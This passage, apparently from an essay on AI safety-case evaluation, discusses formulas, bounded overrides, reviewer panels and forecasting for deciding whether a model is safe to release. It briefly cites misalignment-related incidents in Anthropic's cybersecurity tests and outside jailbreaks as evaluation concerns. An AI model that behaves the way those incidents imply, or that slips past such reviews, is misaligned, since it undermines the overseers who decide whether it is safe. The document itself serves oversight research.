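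The researchers worked through the method for a fictional robotics company and designed suitable tests, but they haven't yet given the tests to anyone. A test of understanding could show that a decision-maker is relying on trust, though it can't make a difficult argument easier. A developer might reasonably treat that reliance as a reason to hold a model back. Barrett and colleagues note that knowing we can't understand a very advanced AI may itself be useful.

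### Dividing the work

People can choose the questions and judge each piece of evidence, and a formula can then combine their answers. This arrangement has the most research behind it, since Dawes recommended it and the 136 studies broadly support it. It should reduce the inconsistency that weakens expert judgement. For a new model, it works only if people include the right questions and know whether each answer counts for or against safety. Neither METR nor the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case combined their findings with a formula, so their work provides no direct evidence on whether one would have improved their verdicts.

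Another option is to let the formula give a verdict and allow people to override it within limits. The evidence from sales forecasts supports overrides made for a specific reason, and the research on clinicians supports limiting them. Wrongly calling a model safe does much more harm than wrongly calling it unsafe, so the limits should be stricter for overrides toward "safe". A reviewer might need only a plausible written reason to change a verdict from "safe" to "unsafe", but new evidence and outside agreement to change it from "unsafe" to "safe". Anthropic made an override of the first kind when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, despite its own arguments against doing so. The Opus 4.6 verdict was closer to the second kind, since staff opinion replaced tests that the model had passed.

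Averaging the judgments of independent reviewers reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. If nine forecasters each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 3.3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is about 7.5 points, and adding more forecasters would not bring it below about 7.1. The Forecasting Research Institute's result on programming problems is an example of a shared error.

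Panels may be more useful for finding problems than for averaging opinions. Suppose each of six reviewers independently has a 20% chance of noticing a new danger. At least one of them will notice it 74% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 1.7% of the time. A panel that votes straight away would nearly always miss the danger, while one that first collects everyone's concerns would usually hear about it. The DeepMind reviewers recommend individual assessment followed by group discussion, because this order protects people from the developer's framing and from one another's. Collecting every concern also produces false alarms, which someone has to investigate.

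Developers can use these arrangements together, and could start comparing them on outcomes that are known soon after release. Before each release, reviewers could separately estimate how likely it is that outsiders will find a serious jailbreak within a month, or that users will report a behaviour the tests missed. The developer could then score each reviewer, the panel's average and an equal-weight formula against what happened. A few releases a year would still give a short record, but reviewers could make many such predictions for each one, and they would get some of the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for sound intuition.
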